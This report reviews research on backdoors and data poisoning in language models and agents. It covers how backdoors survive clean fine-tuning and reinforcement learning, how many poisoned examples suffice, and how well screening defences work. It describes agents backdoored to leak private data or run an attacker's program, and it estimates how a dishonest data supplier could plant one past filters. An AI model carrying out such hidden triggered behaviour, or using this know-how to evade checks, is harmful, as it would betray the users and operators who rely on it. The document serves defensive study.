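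It's harder to say whether one group's backdoors were stronger. Both groups' backdoors started with success rates of about 100%, the maximum, so the rates don't show how far the backdoor loss would have to rise before they began to fall. Boisvert and colleagues found that the amount of poison affects how well a backdoor carries over to a new task. They trained agents with 7 billion weights on shop data and tested them on airline tasks without further training. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases when 5% of the shop data was poisoned, and in 98% when half was. For agents with 3 billion weights, the figures were 1% and 55%. Boisvert and colleagues used the most heavily poisoned agents for the clean fine-tuning test. That choice is reasonable if the publisher controls all the training, but it makes the backdoor harder to remove.

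The groups also scored success differently. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent carry out a whole task, while Zhan and colleagues gave it part of a saved coding session and scored only its next response. A whole task may give the backdoor more than one chance to work.

Of the two results, the coding experiment is probably closer to what a serious agent developer would see, because it used more training on data that matched the job. Its 8% attack success rate is still far from safe, since an attacker who gets 20 independent attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can leave a comment in a file that many agents read could easily get that many attempts.

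### More clean data, and different clean data

Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-weight model to see whether the remaining 20% would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same traces lowered it only to 17%. They then trained a copy of the model on 4,871 traces it had not been trained on before, and after 3,100 more updates the rate was 2%. A second copy, which they kept training on the old traces, was still at 16% when they stopped after 800 updates.

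This suggests that repeating old examples achieves little once the model has learned them. The experiment doesn't prove it, because the copy trained on fresh data also trained for longer, and its new traces were of failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the old ones were of successful attempts. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model was still as useful after training on so many failures.

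The backdoor survived much better in an earlier version of the experiment. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 40% for the model with 7 billion weights and 49% for the one with 3 billion, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Zhan and colleagues had not kept the publisher's and the buyer's coding tasks strictly apart in the earlier version. But the data used to implant the backdoor shared only two complete traces with the buyer's data, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. Choosing different examples may be enough to double the survival rate, or to multiply it by six in the smaller model. A buyer should therefore be wary of using either set of figures to estimate the risk in its own model.

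### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Many builders follow supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with reinforcement learning on tasks. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored shop agent this way on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

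Zhan and colleagues found a similar result in coding agents that had already undergone clean fine-tuning. The attack success rates were 8%, 20% and 7% before reinforcement learning, and 7%, 20% and 8% after it.

Rewarding the agent for completing tasks does not penalize the backdoor behavior. The trigger never appears during this training, so the agent never takes the harmful action. Even if the trigger did appear, the agent would lose no reward for the harmful action as long as it still completed the task.

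The coding result may also be due to how little the reinforcement learning could change the weights. It consisted of 150 updates with a step size of at most 0.0000005, a hundredth of the one used in supervised fine-tuning. By the rough measure above, it could move the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as supervised fine-tuning could. Such a small change was unlikely to remove much, and a longer run might remove more.

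In some tests, the attack success rate rose. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 trials, a rise of that size could be due to chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the rate in the model with 7 billion weights rose from 51% to 70% on the same kind of test, which would seldom happen by chance. Zhan and colleagues say they have not determined what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

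Neither group tested whether a backdoor would survive training as extensive as Composer 2's later training. A backdoor might not survive that much training on varied data.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

In the cases so far, the publisher planted the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an honest publisher whose pre-training data came from the open web. The attacker could only add documents to that data, had no access to the weights, and didn't know how anyone would train the model afterwards.

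Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% came from the attacker. They then used supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning, all of it clean, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. In the main test, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's staff would type in their normal work.

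Right after pre-training, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives its tasks. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. In the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The buyer's harmless examples had lowered the backdoor loss in the formula.

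These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. A model that produced the command in only about 8% of attempts could therefore score 92.7%. They chose this measure because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times. That is a fair reason, but comparing 92.7% with Zhan and colleagues' 20% would mislead readers about which backdoor was stronger.

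The success rate also depended heavily on the model's size, the trigger and the style of the poisoned documents. After all the training, it was 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. It was 10.5% in the largest model when the trigger was a rare string of characters, and 3.2% for the company-name trigger when the poisoned documents had a different style. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size throughout their tests, but they lacked the resources to check this.

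Accuracy tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without a trigger, the agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

A buyer who tested the base model for harmful commands before fine-tuning would have found very few, even with the right trigger. The buyer needs to repeat its safety tests on the finished agent, because a clean result on the base model doesn't show that the agent is safe. A dishonest publisher could presumably exploit the same effect, since it controls all of the pre-training data rather than just 0.1%.

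### Publishers who prepare for later training

A publisher knows that buyers will fine-tune its model and can prepare the backdoor for fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before release, intending to make the backdoor last. The publisher had no access to the buyer's data, so this training used other examples of the same kind of task.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after clean fine-tuning | Durable backdoor after clean fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Durable backdoor after reinforcement learning |
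|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 74% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 37% | 8% | 36% |

The preparation helped at every model size, but by very different amounts. When Zhan and colleagues combined it with another research group's method for the same purpose, the success rate after clean fine-tuning was 100% in the model with 7 billion weights. They tested this combination only in the earlier version of the experiment, where even the ordinary backdoor kept a 40% success rate.

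These results weaken the case for treating the 7–20% figures as typical. Those figures are for backdoors that the publisher did nothing to protect, and an attacker who put effort into training and releasing a model would probably try to protect its backdoor.

The ordinary backdoor also damaged the largest model. It solved 101 of 300 standard coding problems before Zhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor and 20 afterward, and the buyer's training did not bring the score back up. A buyer who knew the original score would not keep such a model, which makes this result less realistic than the others. The damage isn't inevitable, since the two smaller models had solved none of the problems originally and solved a few after the implant, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models lost nothing.

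### Decisions for the buyer

The refund firm has to choose which weights to update. Updating all of them costs more than freezing most of the model, but it makes both attacks harder, and it also reduced subliminal learning. Full fine-tuning is the more secure choice if the firm can afford it, though it doesn't repair a poisoned model, as the shop agent showed.

The firm can also check the download with its own test set. Gu and colleagues note that models in online repositories usually come with validation data, and a publisher who chose that data could make a damaged model look sound. If the download is a modified copy of a well-known model, the firm can run both on the same problems. A large unexplained drop, like the one from 101 to 20, is a reason to reject the copy.

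The firm also benefits from keeping the 25,000 examples and the training settings in a form that works with another base model. If someone later finds a backdoor in its current one, the firm can start again from a different publisher's weights instead of relying on further training to remove the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring an agent's actions is more practical than trying to guarantee clean pre-training data, because whatever the trigger, their backdoor does harm only when the agent runs a particular command. The refund agent doesn't need to run programs from the internet, so the firm can block that completely. The firm can't block refunds, and a backdoor that issued them to the wrong people would look much more like the agent's normal work, so the £50 limit still matters.

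## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

One of the dialogue vendor's 50 writers produces about 400 of the refund firm's 25,000 training examples, or 1.6%. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, say 5%, that writer can't plant one alone, and every honest example the firm adds makes the attack harder. If it needs a fixed number, say 100 examples, the writer has four times as many as needed, and adding honest data doesn't help.

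Earlier research on poisoning pre-training data mostly assumed that poisoned examples make up a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker has to write more poisoned text as models grow, because larger models train on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough.

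### A fixed number of documents in pre-training

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using training compute efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

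They tested a harmless backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

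The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A constant number becomes a tiny share of a large dataset:

| Documents in the training set | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed if the attack took 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 100,000 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. The attacker needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain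 number of successive updates that include poison, and that putting more poisoned examples in each batch spreads them over fewer updates.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models. Kimi K2.5, for example, is 80 times the size of the largest model in these experiments.

### A fixed number of examples in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the refund firm's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased a hundredfold.

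The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. They could upload data and change a few settings but couldn't see how OpenAI trained the model. For the language-switching backdoor, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

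Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = (2 / n)<sup>0.9<sup>β</sup></sup>

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and the rate approaches 100% as the exponent approaches zero. Forty poisoned examples give a success rate of 91% in a dataset of 1,000 and 85% in a dataset of 100,000. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate.

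The formula is more useful for showing the shape of the relationship than for calculating how many poisoned examples are enough. As printed, it gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit almost as well.

The buyer's training settings changed the required number of poisoned examples more than the amount of clean data did. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate (the step size η) and only 20 at the highest. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when mixed evenly through the dataset, which is the mixture builders normally create by shuffling their data. Poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

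Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different kind of poison. Their attacker was a contractor or annotator who could write requests and answers but put no harmful text in the answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The attack's success rate levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, with the models giving harmful answers to 60–80% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The threshold didn't change much with the size of the dataset or the model.

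When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data, the model needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn its response to the trigger, and the smaller Llama then gave harmful answers only 20% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo also learned to respond to the trigger but never gave a harmful answer. The number of poisoned examples needed to teach a model a trigger may therefore not be enough to cause damage.

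### Thresholds for agents

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would make their agents send private information to an outside server.

| Agent | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tools | About 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Shop tools | About 4,000 | 80 | 1.02% |
| Shop tools | About 4,000 | 100 | 97.13% |
| Websites | About 45,000 | 225 | Smallest number with any effect |
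| Websites | About 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

In the shop, 80 poisoned examples accomplish almost nothing, but adding 20 more gives the supplier a reliable backdoor. The threshold may differ for another model or task, so a buyer can't treat 80 as a safe allowance.

We can't tell from these experiments whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because they used only one dataset size for each agent. The website agent needed more poisoned examples than the shop agent but a smaller share, 1% against 2.5%. The agents' tasks and triggers also differed.

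Boisvert and colleagues did test model size, with 200 poisoned examples in the shop. The attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Larger models generally learn more from each example, as *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) notes, and this may apply to poisoned examples too. It could also help explain why the number needed in pre-training stayed constant, since the larger models had more clean data to dilute the poison but perhaps needed less of it. Wan and colleagues found the largest model easier to poison in one experiment and harder in another, but a buyer has no good reason to expect a larger base model to be safer.

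The choice of trigger made an even bigger difference. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the website data, or more than 2,000 examples, a trigger of ordinary words worked 98.2% of the time, but a random string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate to only 59%. The higher poisoning rate also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%, a drop that a buyer might notice.

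### When the share decides

The success of Phantom Transfer, the attack that passes on a teacher model's bias in favor of a person or a religion, depends instead on the poisoned share of the dataset. Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean answers in varying proportions and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on the result. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, which had twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% share.

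Draganov and colleagues contrast this with Souly's result. Their test is much narrower. It covers one preference in one student model and compares datasets that differ twofold in size, whereas Souly and colleagues increased dataset size a hundredfold.

A likely explanation is that every clean answer counteracts the poisoned ones. If 40% of the answers in a dataset lean slightly towards a religion and the other 60% don't, the model fits the data best by leaning that way about 40% of the time, whether there are 5,000 answers or 10,000.

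A trigger is different because it occurs only in the poisoned examples. Every example that contains it shows the attacker's behaviour, even if the buyer adds a million clean examples without it. As with the name in the simple review classifier, the attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the rule, which is a number of examples rather than a percentage of the dataset.

This is an interpretation, and neither group tested the two kinds of poison side by side. If it is right, the buyer should ask whether honest examples would contradict the behaviour an attacker wants. They would contradict a general bias towards a brand, so a supplier of 1% of the data could do little to create one, but they wouldn't contradict a bias that appears only with a rare trigger.

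### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make an attack work better. They repeated the subliminal-learning experiment with number lists, but told the teacher to speak only German. Every poisoned request contained the same user name, the trigger, and none of the teacher's answers contained a word of German. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, from requests without that name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name and never when it didn't.

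The longer training that came with the extra data doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps had no effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then mostly associates German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German-speaking teacher, which leaves only the name to go with German. This fits the explanation based on contradiction, but it means that clean data may not only fail to dilute a backdoor but also supply the contrast from which the model learns when to use it.

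The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave outdated bird names as answers, which made models write like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, models answered at most 10% of triggered questions in this style. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 72% in one model and 77% in another. When Clarke and colleagues cut the poisoned examples to 100 and kept the dataset the same size, the second model's rate fell to 7.7%.

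A buyer might test a new supplier by training a small model on that supplier's batch alone. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that this test could find no backdoor even if the batch would create one when mixed with other data. The test should therefore use the mixture the buyer plans to train on.

### How much the test conditions matter

Before these studies, most papers reported success at a given poisoning rate, but Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that such figures can depend heavily on the experimental setup. They reran four attacks on image classifiers in conditions close to the original ones and got success rates of 92%, 88%, 86% and 69%. Adding random flips and crops to the training sharply lowered the first two rates, and other ordinary changes had similar effects. The 69% attack fell to 18% on a more widely used network. The 92% attack, designed to make the model misclassify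 one chosen picture, succeeded only 7% of the time when that picture was mirrored. Three of the attacks fell below 20% when the buyer's network differed from the one the attacker had used to prepare the poison.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate at 1% while varying the dataset size. Success rates changed, but with no consistent trend across attacks, so a percentage without a dataset size isn't enough to estimate how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

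They then tested six attacks under the same rules. The attacker could make only small changes to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%), and the buyer trained the model from random weights. Five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the best succeeded 26% of the time.

That success rate is much lower than in the language-model experiments, probably mainly because the type of poison was different. The image attacks relied on tiny changes calculated for a particular network. The language-model attackers could write both the request and the answer, so they didn't need to design their poison for a model close to the buyer's. An attacker who can only slightly alter correctly labelled items is much less likely to succeed than one hired to write the training examples.

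### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish or switching to German is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated one might need more poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues' results with 100 traces suggest that the number can stay small in fine-tuning, even for an agent that has to call a tool and send it the right information.

The required amount may well be larger in pre-training. Hu and colleagues had to poison 0.1% of their training text, or 100 million tokens, to make an agent reliably run an attacker's program. That is about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0005%, roughly the amount of text in those documents, the attack still worked on some requests in the largest model, with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size throughout, so their results don't show whether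 this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset.

Later training might also remove the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues' results give this some support. In their Llama experiments, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 examples that taught it to answer German questions in English brought the rate below 30%. But those examples directly countered the backdoor's behaviour, and a buyer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write them. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived every later stage of clean training.

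Later training offers the least protection against someone who poisons the fine-tuning data they supply, because fine-tuning is often the last stage before the model reaches customers.

### A supplier with 1% of the data

Suppose a buyer fine-tunes a language model on 50,000 examples, and one supplier provides 500 of them (1%). The supplier wants to plant a backdoor while keeping most of its examples clean, in case the buyer reads a sample. The experiments indicate roughly how many it would have to poison.

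| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of the supplier's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo switches language | 50–90 | 10–18% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama gives harmful answers | About 50 | 10% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent leaks information | 100 | 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, website agent leaks information | 454 | 91% |
| Draganov and colleagues, model prefers a religion | 40% of the whole dataset, or 20,000 | 40 times what it has |

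By these figures, the supplier could plausibly plant a simple backdoor with a trigger by poisoning between a tenth and a fifth of its examples, or 0.1–0.2% of the whole dataset. To plant a backdoor like the website agent's, it would have to poison nearly all of its examples. The supplier has almost no chance of giving the model a general preference like those in Phantom Transfer.

The supplier could need more examples for two reasons. Tan and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues in their Llama tests, matched each poisoned example with one in which a harmful request had no trigger and the answer was a refusal. If the buyer's own data contains no such refusals, the supplier may have to provide them too, raising its total from 50 to 100. The supplier also has to use clean-label poison if its examples must survive relabelling. Wan and colleagues' clean-label attack kept getting stronger up to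 400 examples, which is four-fifths of this supplier's output.

In the GPT-3.5-Turbo tests that gave the 50–90 range, the model saw each example once, but many buyers train on their data several times. If an attack's success depends on the number of training updates that include poison, as Souly and colleagues suspect, fewer poisoned examples might be enough in those cases.

Buying more data from other suppliers would hardly help. If the buyer doubles the dataset to 100,000 examples, this supplier's share falls to 0.5%, but it still provides 500 examples, and by Souly and colleagues' formula the attack needs less than one additional poisoned example. Limiting each supplier to fewer than 50 examples would take more than 1,000 suppliers for the original 50,000 examples. Limiting how many examples each person can write is more practical. If ten writers split the supplier's 500 examples equally,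 a single dishonest writer would have to poison all 50 of their examples to reach the lowest figure in the table.

As a working rule, the buyer could assume that anyone who can write 50 examples can plant a backdoor, and check that person's work accordingly. This is cautious for most of the attacks in the table, but 20 examples were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-Turbo at the highest learning-rate setting.

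## Screening a dataset before training

An outside writer may need only about 50 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, so a filter that misses a few dozen may offer little protection. The checks a buyer can run before or during training range from an afternoon of reading to training 250 models instead of one.

### Reading a random sample

If m of a dataset's N examples are poisoned and someone reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned example is approximately

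1 − (1 − m/N)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose 100 of the refund firm's 4,000 traces are poisoned, a rate of 2.5%. Someone who reads 100 traces has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned trace. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, reading 1,000 documents from the set gives only a 22% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reader needs about three divided by the poisoning rate, which is 120 traces in the first case and 12,000 documents in the second. Reading those documents at a minute each would take 200 hours.

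These figures hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned trace they read. If they recognise only one in ten, the effective rate falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, and the chance of catching at least one poisoned trace in a sample of 100 drops from 92% to 22%.

Inspecting images by eye can fail to catch some kinds of poison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people tried to pick out the poisoned image in groups of five, after being told what backdoor triggers typically look like. On all three datasets they were right about one time in five, the same as guessing.

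Reading works better on traces, because a poisoned trace has to show the harmful action. A reader may not notice the web-page trigger that Boisvert and colleagues used, but the trace also shows the agent leaking data to an outside address. Reviewers should read what the agent did more carefully than what it saw. A short program could also list every outside address and tool in the 4,000 traces, so that a person can check each unfamiliar one. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this, but it takes little work and covers every trace instead of a sample.

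### Comparing word counts with a trusted dataset

Counting words also takes little computation. The buyer divides each word's count in the new dataset by its count in a trusted dataset of about the same size, treating a count of zero in the trusted set as one. An invented trigger word that occurs 100 times in the new data and never in the trusted data has a ratio of 100. An ordinary word like "refund" might occur 9,000 times in the new data and 6,000 times in the trusted data, for a ratio of 1.5. The buyer then reads the examples that contain the words with the highest ratios.

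Draganov and colleagues tried this on an existing backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. The method caught every poisoned example and flagged no harmless ones.

A trigger made of ordinary words is harder to find this way. If a common first name occurs 30 times in the trusted data and an attacker adds 100 more uses, the ratio is only about 4, and many harmless words will score higher in a dataset on a new subject. Draganov and colleagues also tried the method on two datasets whose harmless-looking examples change a model's behaviour more broadly. They compared word counts with a reference chosen for the attack and caught every example in a set of facts about Hitler but none in a set about Israeli dishes.

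### Asking a language model to judge each example

A language model can read all 25,000 examples. Draganov and colleagues had one look for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then remove every example in the dataset that matched those themes. On the data with the made-up word, this method also caught all the poison, with a false-positive rate of 6%. On a clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the examples. At that rate, the firm would have 1,950 harmless examples to discard or re-read, and re-reading them would take more than 32 hours.

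The judge did better when Draganov and colleagues described the attack to it. They rebuilt two attacks that hide information in the choice of wording, so that no single answer looks odd, and mixed 1,035 poisoned examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. Given the code that the attacker had used, which a buyer won't have, the judge removed all the poisoned examples and none of the ordinary ones.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a harder and more realistic test. The poison was ordinary-looking requests and answers on the dataset's own subject, with no harmful content. The researchers tried a language model that rated each example for relevance, safety and confidentiality, and three programs that look for unusual text. Most of these set-ups found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are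 correct, so a filter that managed 38% on both would score 0.38.

### Guardrail models on agent traces

Guardrail models are language models trained to spot harmful content, usually in conversations with a deployed model. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on their two kinds of poisoned traces, those that a dishonest supplier had altered directly and those in which a teacher had obeyed planted text. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples caught, followed by the false-positive rate.

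| Guardrail model | Altered traces, websites | Altered traces, shop tools | Planted text, websites | Planted text, shop tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

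GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate on directly altered traces, flagging 7.8% of them in the shop, but it also flagged 51.8% of the clean data there. Filtering with it would make that dataset worse. With 4,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, it would remove about 2,072 clean examples and 8 poisoned ones, raising the poisoning rate from 2.4% to 4.6%.

Boisvert and colleagues traced these false alarms to the shop tasks, which are full of addresses and card numbers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reacts to personal details even when no one is misusing them. In the planted-text data, they also counted a detection only if the model flagged the right step, and it often flagged a customer's message instead of the tool output containing the planted text. A buyer who discarded every trace with a flag on any step would presumably remove more of the poison, but also many clean traces.

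AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the examples with planted web text and had no false positives, by far the best result in the table. It would still miss about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. (Boisvert and colleagues give 372, which corresponds to a catch rate of 70%.) They argue that the remaining examples are enough for an attack, because there are well over the 225 that had some effect on their web agent. But there are fewer than the 454 used in the nearly perfect attack, and both the 225 and the 454 were directly altered traces, so it's uncertain how well 381 examples of planted text would work. The check takes few resources and, on this evidence, is worth running on web traces.

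The shop figures are more discouraging. Even the 20.8% catch rate leaves 158 of 200 poisoned traces in the dataset, well above the 100 that were enough with directly altered traces.

Detection is difficult partly because agents routinely send data to outside servers in legitimate work, so a judge has to compare the action with what the user asked for. Boisvert and colleagues also think the planted text misled some of the guardrails, as it had misled the teacher, because two of them caught even less of this data than of the directly altered web traces.

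### Looking for outliers inside the model

A model may separate poisoned examples from clean ones even when a person can't. Each layer of the model turns an example into a list of numbers, called a representation. A model that has learned a backdoor uses the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, so triggered examples can end up with different representations from clean examples with the same label. Activation clustering sorts each label's representations into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect.

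Spectral signatures, a method from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), uses the same kind of evidence. The buyer does the following:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. For one label at a time, collect the representation R of every example, taken from one of the later layers.
3. Calculate the average representation for that label and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
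5. Give each example the score ((R − average) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the buyer thinks likely.
7. Train a new model from random weights on what is left.

Suppose a label has 95 clean examples that lie close to 0 along v and 5 poisoned ones close to 10. The average is about 0.5. The clean examples score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90, so they are easy to tell apart.

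Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where each label has 5,000 images. They added 250 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, and the trained model misclassified more than 90% of triggered test images. After they filtered the data and retrained the model, its misclassification rate was within 1 percentage point of a clean model's. The method didn't work on the raw pixels, because the images varied too much in other ways for the poisoned group to stand out.

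It works best when the poison isn't rare. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the group and σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction. At a 5% share, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 0.4%, which is 100 examples in the firm's 25,000, they have to be about 39σ apart. The method can work at shorter distances, but the guarantee no longer applies. Free-text answers don't come with labels either, so the firm can't divide the data into small groups in which the poison would be a larger share.

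An attacker can also make poisoned examples resemble honest ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on correctly labelled images with a concealed trigger. The test gave the method an advantage by revealing which label was poisoned, and the method flagged 135 images from a set containing 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of labels, it found none of the poisoned images, whereas picking 135 at random would have found roughly 15.

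The choice of direction also matters. The original method uses only the direction of greatest variation, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) notes that later work on code tried several others. Code datasets clearly need a good filter, since every attack in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reached a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

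*GradSentry* (2026), a newer method for language models, examines gradients instead of representations. It computes how each example alone would change the weights and measures how evenly that change is spread across directions. The paper reports that poisoned examples produce a more even spread and that the method removed backdoor data across several datasets, attacks and poisoning rates. Because the method doesn't compare examples with one another, it may suit small datasets better than clustering does. However, it needs a lot of memory, and the paper tested it only on supervised fine-tuning.

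### Phantom Transfer against 11 defences

Draganov and colleagues tested many of these methods on Phantom Transfer, an attack in which a teacher model's bias in favour of a person, country or religion passes to the student model through answers that don't mention it. Of the 11 data-level defences they count, ten are real attempts to stop the attack and one is a control that removes a random tenth of the examples.

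No word-count filter or judge caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. This was true even of a judge that was given the target, the teacher and a description of the attack. Detection was low partly because the researchers had already used a similar judge to delete every answer it flagged as suspicious. A real attacker could do the same with whichever judge buyers commonly use.

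The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject as its favourite after training on the filtered or rewritten data. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

| What the researchers did to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a random tenth | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Compared word counts with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
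| Used a judge that knew about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Had another model rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Used a classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

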